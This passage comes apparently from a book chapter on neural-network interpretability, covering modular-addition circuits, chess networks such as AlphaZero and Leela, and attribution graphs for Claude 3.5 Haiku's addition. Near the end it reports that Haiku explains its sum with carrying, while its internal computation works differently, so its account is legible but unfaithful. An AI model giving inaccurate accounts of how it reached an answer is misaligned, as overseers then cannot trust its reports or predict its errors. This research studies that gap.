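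Ablation showed that the network depends on the five frequencies. Removing any one of them from the logits significantly increased the loss, while removing any other frequency did not. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70 per cent. When the researchers deleted the ten directions from the neuron activations, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with short formulas in sines and cosines of a single frequency, and accuracy did not change. Nobody has managed a comparable replacement for the neurons in the gradient-trained skull network.

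In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain how neurons that only add and apply ReLU can multiply cosines, using a simpler network without attention, trained modulo 23. Squaring a sum produces a product, since (u + v)² = u² + 2uv + v². ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|. The x terms cancel across the network's many neurons, leaving the |x| terms, which rise on both sides of zero roughly as x² does. To check this, the researchers replaced ReLU with |x| or x² after training, and the network still got every sum right. With x or x³, accuracy fell to about 4 per cent, the rate expected from guessing among 23 answers.

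### What changed before accuracy did

Once they knew the final rule, Nanda and colleagues searched saved versions of the network for its beginnings, using two measures. Restricted loss is calculated with only the five key frequencies kept in the logits, and it shows how well the general rule works on its own. Excluded loss is calculated on the training pairs with those frequencies removed, so it shows how well the network does by memorisation.

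For the first 1,400 passes, excluded loss fell along with ordinary training loss, so the network was fitting its examples without the waves. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, training and test loss barely moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, which means the network was gradually coming to rely on the general rule. Most of the circuit formed during these 8,000 passes, although this could not be seen from accuracy alone. Test loss dropped suddenly only between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as the memorised solution disappeared.

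Weight decay drives the change. The circular rule solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs, and the networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. Here weight decay led to a compact rule that people could eventually read, but as the taxi network showed, it does not favour readable rules as such. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) predicts that the delay before grokking grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the parameter sizes of the memorising and generalising solutions. Modular multiplication has a larger ratio than modular addition, and networks took about 3.5 times as long to grok it modulo 97.

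The two loss measures require the key frequencies of the finished network, so they can explain the jump only after it has happened. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when such a jump will come.

The frequencies a network ends up with depend largely on its random starting values. He and colleagues show that each neuron begins with a random mixture of all the frequencies. Training amplifies them at different rates, and the one that starts largest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights grows fastest and comes to dominate. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a neuron trained alone need not settle on one frequency. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that a rule's ability to solve the task does not explain why training finds it, and tries to derive the waves from the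 statistics of the training data.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the name "clock algorithm" to the rule derived above. They trained similar networks modulo 59. The clock algorithm has to multiply, and attention can help because it scales information from one input by an amount that depends on another. To test networks without this help, they also trained a version with constant attention. It was just as accurate, but the clock formula described its outputs poorly.

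The constant-attention network takes the average of the two points on the circle, which is the midpoint of the line between them:

midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, and these lines divide the disc like the cuts in a pizza. The remaining job is to double the angle. ReLU neurons can do that with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The logit for c is then approximately

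|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The second factor is the clock's output, and the extra factor depends on how far apart a and b are. Modulo 7 with k = 1, the sums 1 + 1, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 all have the answer 2, but the right answer scores 1, 0.90 and 0.22. Opposite points are worse still, because their midpoint is always the centre. On an ordinary clock face, the rule gives the same output for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. Using several circles compensates for this, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. With one circle left, the constant-attention network got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and with three it got 91.4 per cent.

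Averaging also creates false peaks. A formula from He and colleagues gives their size for a network that adds its two inputs, squares the result and represents every frequency evenly. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the right answer, 2, scores 2.5 units. The false peaks are at 3 (the answer to 5 + 5) and 1 (the answer to 4 + 4), and are much lower, at 0.75 units each. Every other answer scores −1.

On a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the constant-attention network's outputs, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula. A researcher who had tried only the clock formula might have accepted that fit and looked no further. Zhong and colleagues also varied the strength of attention continuously and found that their measures switched from pizza to clock at a strength that depended on the network's width.

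Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that reached full accuracy had circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers left detailed analysis of those for later.

### One template for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the clock and the pizza are versions of one procedure, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us find a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is on both lists.

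This cannot work exactly for 113, which is prime and so has no smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues propose that each neuron instead responds to a group of numbers that lie close together on its own circle. The table for 5 + 4 shows how such groups narrow down the answer. Frequency k = 1 gives positive values to 1, 2 and 3, k = 2 to 2, 5 and 6, and k = 3 to 0, 2 and 4. Only 2 is in all three groups. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a good margin grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and the number in their trained networks grew the same way.

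Researchers tested this account on networks with one to four layers. In networks without attention, they could replace every neuron with simple sine waves and keep full accuracy. Transformers needed more complicated waves after the first layer. When the modulus was 66, which, unlike 113, is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that correspond to exact remainders.

McCracken and colleagues compare their template to a search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures. This is a reasonable but loose sense of "the same algorithm". The clock and pizza formulas still make different predictions for numbers that are far apart, so anyone who wants to know where a network is likely to fail needs the more detailed description.

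In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that there is little difference to reconcile. They downloaded two networks that Zhong and colleagues had released as examples of the clock and the pizza, and plotted the values entering the ReLU neurons for one frequency. Both networks showed the pizza's disc of midpoints. Hundreds of newly trained networks with ordinary and constant attention also had nearly identical patterns. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

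If they are right, part of the mechanism given for the textbook example of a recovered algorithm has been wrong since 2023. Even so, both measurements can be correct, because Nanda and colleagues measured cos(w(a+b)) after the ReLU and the disc appears before it. The argument also assumes that neurons are close to simple waves and embeddings are close to circles, so it does not explain the many networks whose embeddings were not circular.

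### Several circuits for one behaviour

Researchers could test the clock against the pizza because the two formulas predict different outputs. Rival explanations may also predict all the same outputs and differ only in the internal computation they describe. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests for circuits can single out one explanation in that case. They call this the problem of identifiability, a term from statistics.

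The main example is XOR, a logical operation that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Two ways to compute it are "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They always give the same result, but when both inputs are 1, the two intermediate values are 1 and 1 in the first method and 0 and 0 in the second. A claim that a network uses one of these methods is therefore a claim about its intermediate values.

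Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 sub-networks that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, the activations in each sub-network were consistent with 535.8 ways of assigning logic gates to neurons, giving 45,543 explanations in total. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps when they changed the values. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, in 159 placements.

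The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, presumably because this left less of the network free for alternatives.

Causal abstraction tries to match the variables of a simple algorithm to parts of a network so that changing either has the same effect. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that this method becomes vacuous if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated. The paper's matchings reached over 80 per cent accuracy even in untrained networks with random parameters.

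### How much uniqueness matters

Some philosophers of science would not see this as a problem. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the system, and two explanations that both do so can coexist. Méloux and colleagues take this option seriously and give the example of classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results. For people who want a single explanation, they suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest circuit would be enough.

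The count of 45,543 also mixes two kinds of disagreement. Two explanations may involve different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different neurons, which seems much less serious. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that disagreements about location can be harmless. They ran an automatic circuit search on five language models that had to copy a repeated sequence, using common words in some runs and rare words in others. The 75 resulting circuits had different connections, but connections found with one group of words also worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits kept at least 99 per cent of their performance.

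As a check, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and the same tests did detect the difference. Their explanation is that models contain redundant routes and the search picks among them somewhat arbitrarily. This partly answers the worry about location, but it does not help with XOR networks that fit two different recipes. The study also did not look for differences among features inside a component.

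Individual neurons can also be redundant. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave small language models questions that need two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from Simba to his enemy, Scar. Overwriting 12 neurons with their values from the first step alone usually switched the model's preferred answer from the final one (Scar) to the intermediate one (Simba). Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full set switched the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common each switched it on their own. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less sure of its original answer and in 4 of the 13 where it was surer. Yavuz chose the cutoff between these groups after seeing some of the results, so the difference needs a fresh test.

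Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how ablation can mislead about what neurons do. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other countries had almost no effect. The neurons carried a nearly constant signal that the model needed for every question, and Yavuz found no sign that it held information about any particular capital.

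Two other papers propose changes in how researchers report such findings. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects that causal abstraction gives a yes-or-no verdict even though explanations can be partly right, as the clock evidently was. *Position* (2026), a paper on the hidden assumptions behind causal claims, proposes that researchers state those assumptions, for instance that a circuit contains every pathway that matters. The XOR results suggest that this is necessary.

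### The price of a full account

Modular addition was a favourable test case. The right answers were known, a computer could run all 12,769 inputs, and the mathematics of waves on a circle already existed. The learned rule was also fairly orderly, so it was hard to work out mainly because nobody would have thought of adding whole numbers this way. Even so, Nanda and colleagues report that the analysis took "significant amounts of manual effort" and that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task.

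Their account also left a step unexplained. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they showed which waves come out of the ReLU neurons but not how the neurons produce them. Zhong and colleagues described a similar layer by running every possible input through it. This gives a complete table but no shorter explanation, and it would be impossible with many more inputs. He and colleagues explained much of this step for two-layer networks in 2026, three years after the original paper.

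When a network has one hidden layer and receives plain, untrained codes for its numbers, the number of frequencies it uses is about half the modulus. Adding a trainable embedding or another layer cuts this to a handful. McCracken and colleagues, who found this, do not know why it happens or how many neurons a network needs for each frequency.

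## Chess programs trained only to win

Researchers could run every possible input for modular addition, but chess has far too many positions for that. Its strongest programs also play better than the people who study them. One of these programs, AlphaZero, reached that level without seeing any human games. DeepMind introduced it in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), all earlier strong chess programs had searched through moves using hand-written rules specific to chess. AlphaZero replaced those rules with a neural network. The same design also learned Go and the Japanese game shogi, although a network trained on chess can't play Go well.

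### How AlphaZero learns from results

AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces two outputs. The policy gives each possible move a probability, and the value predicts the result of the game. Monte Carlo tree search uses both to explore continuations. It tends to try moves with a high policy probability, checks the value of the positions they lead to, and returns more often to moves that turn out well. AlphaZero normally plays the move the search visited most. Because the search combines the network's quick evaluations of hundreds of positions, this move can differ from the one the policy rated most probable.

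Training starts from random parameters. AlphaZero plays against itself, running 800 simulations before each move, and gradient descent then adjusts the network to reduce

loss = error of the value − Σ π(m) log p(m)

plus a penalty on the parameters. Here p(m) is the policy's probability for move m, and π(m) is the share of visits that the search gave it. If the policy gave a knight move 30 per cent but the search spent 600 of its 800 visits on it, the target for that move is 75 per cent. A better network makes the next searches better, and those searches provide better targets. Apart from the rules of chess, the only outside information in this loop is who won. Nothing rewards the network for reasoning in a way that a chess player would recognise.

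### Human concepts in the network

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. Many came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with hand-written formulas for things like king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers added 116 of their own, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. For each concept, they trained probes on positions from human games, at each of the network's 20 blocks of layers and at many points during training.

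Many concepts were hard to read from the network until about 32,000 steps into the million-step training run. After that, the probes' accuracy rose quickly across the early blocks and usually levelled off by the tenth. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), a longer version of the study, reports that from 64,000 steps onwards, a probe at the tenth block explained more than 75 per cent of the variance in Stockfish's overall score. Other concepts, many of them about pawns, remained almost unreadable.

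The researchers also tried to predict the network's value output from a weighted sum of human concepts. Material, meaning the pieces each side has left, mattered early on, and the weights of the pieces approached their textbook values after 128,000 training steps. King safety and mobility became important only from about 32,000 steps. Before seeing the other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, noticed a similar order in games between saved versions of AlphaZero. He thought the version from 16,000 steps valued material crudely. It lost all 100 games to the version from 32,000 steps, which itself misjudged attacks on the king.

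Networks trained with different random seeds did not always favour the same moves. In the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four networks assigned about 90 per cent of the probability to one reply, and the other two assigned nearly as much to a different reply. Many experts consider the two moves equally good. As with the taxi network's angle of rotation, the metric did not determine the choice.

The probes do not show whether the network uses the human concepts they detect, and this is hard to test because chess concepts are so entangled. A probe for king safety may be detecting something else that usually accompanies a safe king. The rules of chess often prevent researchers from changing one concept while leaving the rest alone. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. McGrath and colleagues also considered overwriting activations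 directly, but warned that this could put the network into a state that never occurs in play, so that its output would no longer make sense. They describe their findings as correlations. One of Stockfish's measures, of imbalances between the two sides' pieces, was readable in early blocks but not in the last one, and it had almost no weight in predicting the value.

Human concepts also describe the later blocks less well. The probes for threats were most accurate in the early blocks and much less accurate after that. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline in a different chess network, from up to 85 per cent accuracy in early layers to 50–65 per cent in deeper ones. The later layers may no longer use the concept, or they may store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. When McGrath and colleagues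 split AlphaZero's activations into recurring patterns without using human concepts, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

### Concepts that grandmasters could learn

Several of the same researchers then went looking for knowledge that chess players lack. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) treated a concept as a direction v in the network's activations. To find one, they took a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and compared it with lines that the search had considered and rejected. They then looked for the v that solves

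minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and rejected lines. (The search has to exclude v = 0, which would satisfy every condition.) Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in v, favours directions that involve few neurons. Suppose two neurons have activations (2, 5) and then (3, 7) in the preferred line, and (2, 4) and then (4, 3) in the rejected one. The direction (0, 1) qualifies, because 5 is more than 4 and 7 is more than 3. The direction (1, 0) fails at the second step. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

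The researchers concentrated on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, then filtered the resulting concepts for teachability. For each concept, they collected other positions in which the same direction separated good lines from bad ones. They then picked an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished network less than 20 per cent of the time, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

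The novelty filter removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. It ran AlphaZero's games and human games through AlphaZero's network, then tested whether a concept's direction was easier to rebuild from the main directions in AlphaZero's games than from those in the human games. This is only a rough measure of whether an idea is new to people. The concepts came from AlphaZero's games, which probably gave those games an advantage in the comparison.

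Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts that remained. Each attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
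|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. In a puzzle illustrating one concept, a grandmaster put a bishop on the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the black king so much that White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. Without that advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The score of the grandmaster who studied this concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

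The study had no control group, so the gains may have other causes. Seeing a dozen surprising solutions could teach a player to look for surprising moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think elite players are less susceptible to it. A comparison group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, as some of the student networks did. The puzzles used before and after training may also have differed in difficulty, although the researchers divided them at random. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because 8 rises, 3 ties and 2 falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The improvement is encouraging but less certain than the published error suggests.

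The student networks are better evidence that the concepts are orderly. Those trained on examples of a concept did better on new examples than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They also did better on random positions, so part of the benefit was general. Even so, examples from a direction that grouped unrelated positions would probably not have helped them much. AlphaZero's opacity is therefore different from the disorder in the gradient-trained skull network. Its plan with the bishop is hard to find because it goes against what players learn about developing pieces and protecting the queen, but players can follow the plan once they see the moves.

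People can teach a concept without being able to explain it. The grandmasters learned from examples, as the network had, without being given a rule. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what the puzzles for the bishop concept have in common from AlphaZero's perspective. Fewer than 2 per cent of the candidate concepts survived both filters, so the study also reveals little about the rest of what AlphaZero learned.

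### Looking ahead in a single pass

AlphaZero's search explicitly examines future positions, one at a time. It is less obvious whether its network also looks ahead in the single pass that turns a position into move probabilities. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated this question in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with a design similar to AlphaZero's. They used a version whose network is a transformer with 15 layers and a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Even without search, this network is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

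To test whether Leela's neural network looks ahead, researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that it solved and a weaker network didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to take it, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4.

To test this, the researchers made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied activations from the changed position into a run on the original, one square at a time. At layer 10, copying the activations for the square where the follow-up move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. In each puzzle,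 61 squares were not directly involved, and copying the activations for the most influential of these lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

The team also found an attention head, a component that moves information between squares, that often carried information from the follow-up square back to the square of the immediate move. Setting one number in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention values in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a rook. When the team stopped the relevant heads from passing on information about what the piece could do after the follow-up move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the longer puzzles. A probe predicted the follow-up square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a network with random parameters.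 The interventions make the evidence much stronger than a probe alone would, because changing the information changed the choice of move.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, counting both players' moves, and the seventh seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. When two lines of play were available, disrupting the squares in one often made the network choose the other, so it appears to evaluate more than one continuation. But the mechanism varies with the type of puzzle. The attention head Jenner's team identified matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the next move lands elsewhere. When the opponent replies on a different square, no single head stands out.

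It remains unclear how much of Leela's play depends on look-ahead, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that it looks ahead in every position. They chose positions that are hard to judge at a glance, and their selection favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83 per cent of their puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original collection, and the effects were weaker in puzzles where the reply landed elsewhere.

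### Solutions that the last layers override

A chess network's look-ahead can also work without determining its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found the move a network would choose after each layer by removing the contributions of all later layers. In the team's own tournament, the middle layers, played as separate programs, were rated about 1,000, the second-to-last layer 1,670 and the full network 2,268. In many puzzles, however, an intermediate layer chose the winning move and the full network did not.

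The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" and repeated the look-ahead tests on them. The results were similar to those for solved puzzles but somewhat weaker. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87 per cent of cases, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. In 97 per cent of the puzzles, the network's own value output was higher after the winning move than after the move it chose.

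Sandmann's team suspected that the last layers favour safe play, so they shifted the activations at the second-to-last layer in a direction that puts less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000, the shifted network solved 519 more puzzles but lost 129 that the network had solved without the shift. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so the shift probably does more than remove an override. It may simply make the network more aggressive, which helps with puzzles because many of them reward sacrifices.

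When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, the winning move received 93 per cent of the visits on average. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the network towards the right answer, so a badly chosen metric does not seem to be responsible. The positions had most likely never come up in its training games, where caution usually helps. In actual play, Leela finds the missed moves if it searches enough. But someone who had found only the look-ahead circuit would have wrongly predicted which move the network chooses without search.

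Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, have since tried to describe more of the computation. They replaced Leela's attention and other layers with sparse substitutes, in which only a few features are active at a time. In a detailed case study, they traced tactical considerations through these features, checked them by intervening, and found signs that the network processes several lines of reasoning in parallel. They still describe the internal computation of such networks as "largely opaque". Nobody yet has formulas, like those for modular addition, that describe how Leela looks ahead or how its last layers compare a sacrifice with a safe move.

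## How a language model adds, and how it explains itself

A year before researchers built sparse substitutes for Leela's layers, Anthropic used similar ones on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then its lightweight commercial language model. It published two papers about the model in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to tasks such as writing rhymes, naming state capitals and adding 36 to 59. Unlike a chess network, Haiku can describe in words how it reached an answer, so the researchers could compare its description of the sum with the computation.

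### Building an attribution graph

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Haiku is a transformer, so its layers of neurons alternate with attention steps that move information between tokens. Because single neurons in such a model often respond to several unrelated things, Ameisen's team trained a substitute for the neuron layers, which they call a cross-layer transcoder. It is a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder takes what enters a layer and has to produce what that layer's neurons would have sent out:

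aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁→ₗa₁ + D₂→ₗa₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗaₗ

Here xₗ is the input to layer l, aₗ holds the strengths of that layer's features, ŷₗ is the imitation of the neurons' output, and E and D are learned matrices. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. "Cross-layer" refers to the second line, in which a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one. Training balances accuracy against sparsity, as it does for a sparse autoencoder. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

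The imitation is imperfect. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add the missing difference back in at every layer as an "error node". They also hold the attention patterns fixed at the values they had in Haiku. The corrected substitute gives exactly Haiku's output on that prompt, and the direct effects of one feature on another become simple multiplications. The input to a feature t is then a sum over the earlier nodes s:

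input to t = Σ aₛ × wₛ→ₜ

Each term is one edge of the attribution graph. An earlier feature with activation 3 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 1.5.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program removes the less important nodes. To measure each node's influence on the answer, it rescales the edges into each node so that their sizes add up to 1, multiplies them along every path to the answer, and adds up the results. If a node supplies 40 per cent of a second node's input, and the second supplies half of the answer's input, the first has an influence of 0.2 along that path. Pruning typically removes nine nodes in ten, leaving hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which explain 20 per cent less of the behaviour than the full graph. People then read the texts that activate each feature, label it, and group features that play the same role on this prompt.

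A graph describes the substitute, so the researchers test it by changing features in Haiku itself. When Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. Suppressing the Texas features and activating those for California made Haiku answer "Sacramento", so Haiku was using the step through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel routes like these on almost every prompt they studied.

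### What happens between 36 + 59 and 95

For addition, the researchers recorded each feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the results as a square, with one number along each axis. A feature that depends on the total appears as diagonal stripes, and one that depends on last digits as a regular grid. Like the hidden images of the skull networks, the plot describes the feature completely, but only for these sums.

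One path in the graph estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 57 feed into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. A second path works out the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 feed into a feature for that combination, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. A third path, of intermediate precision, contributes to the size estimate. Near the end, the paths together activate features for a sum ending in 95, and Haiku outputs 95.

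Combining an estimate of the sum with its exact last digit works because numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart. If the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, the answer is 95, because 85 and 105 are both farther from 92. The last digit determines the answer as long as the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. The model doesn't have to carry a 1 from the ones to the tens, because the estimate of the whole sum already includes it.

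The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is an entry in a lookup table, much like the one children memorise. Ameisen and colleagues give a reason why the model needs such a table. Before the threshold, a feature's input is a contribution p from the first number plus a contribution q from the second. Whatever p and q are,

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

A feature adds a score for each of the two numbers and responds when the total is above a threshold. If it responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because those pairs use the same four scores. Neither of them makes 5, so no single feature can pick out all the pairs with a given sum in one step. The model has to recognise narrower combinations first and merge them afterwards.

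Interventions mostly agreed with the graph. When the researchers suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the rest of the last-digit path weakened, while the features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly active. Suppressing the rough-size features did not affect the last-digit path. With the 6 suppressed, Haiku confidently answered 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. Suppressing the 9 should likewise have given 92, which has the same last digit as 6 + 6, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The answer 98 is also consistent with carrying, since 39 + 59 = 98. The independence of the two paths is better evidence against carrying, because in that method the tens digit depends on the ones.

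The lookup feature is also active outside arithmetic prompts. One example is a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6 and the next number was 45. Another is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959 gives the year 1995. Replacing the feature in the citation with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9" changed Haiku's prediction to 1998. Because Haiku reuses the feature in these different contexts, at least part of its arithmetic looks unified. Kumar and colleagues found this kind of reuse missing in GPT-3's sums about pencils and chickens.

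### The method Haiku describes

The researchers then asked Haiku to explain briefly how it got 95. It wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. A graph for this longer conversation contained the same input, lookup and sum features as before.

| | Haiku's description | The attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15, write 5 | 6 and 9 give an answer ending in 5 |
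| Size | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 tens | The whole sum is near 92 |
| Link between them | Carry the 1 | None needed; the paths meet at the end |
| Order | Ones first, then tens | Both at once |

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning. Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training text, and people who explain a sum usually describe carrying. It learned to add because training strengthened the internal connections that made correct answers more likely. Training to reduce prediction error on the text doesn't require the model's explanation to match its method.

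Haiku's explanation is legible (a reader can follow it) but not faithful (it doesn't describe the computation that produced the answer). It is still a valid argument that 95 is correct, but it is a poor guide to Haiku's likely mistakes. Someone who believed it would expect occasional errors from a forgotten carry, whereas the graph suggests that errors should come from a size estimate that is too far off.

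### What the graphs omit

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and the researchers think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms even in those cases. Their simplified diagrams also leave out features they consider necessary but dull, such as ones indicating that the prompt is about mathematics.

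The explanation is incomplete partly because the substitute does not reproduce the original model exactly. For Haiku, its average reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent by the researchers' normalised measure. They also tested the best substitute for a smaller, 18-layer research model without error corrections. Its preferred next token matched the original's in half of the test cases, which excluded easy tokens by including only those the original predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. Error nodes make up the difference between the substitute and the original, but nobody can interpret them.

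The researchers also fix the attention patterns, so a graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why it moved. In one example, the small model had to complete the acronym of a made-up National Digital Analytics Group after the letter N. The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect that its main effect was on attention. For the same reason, the graph of 36 + 59 doesn't show how Haiku brings both numbers together at the equals sign. The researchers also don't know how it recognises that a citation calls for addition.

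A substitute can also produce the right output by different steps from the original. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this on a toy network that computes true-or-false logic by known steps. The transcoder sometimes rewrote a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps. Common sparsity penalties encouraged this, probably because a cross-layer feature can write directly to later layers without activating the features in between. Preliminary evidence suggests similar discrepancies in real language models. The problem is less worrying for the lookup step the model uses to add, since the argument about 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 applies to ordinary neurons as well as to transcoder features.

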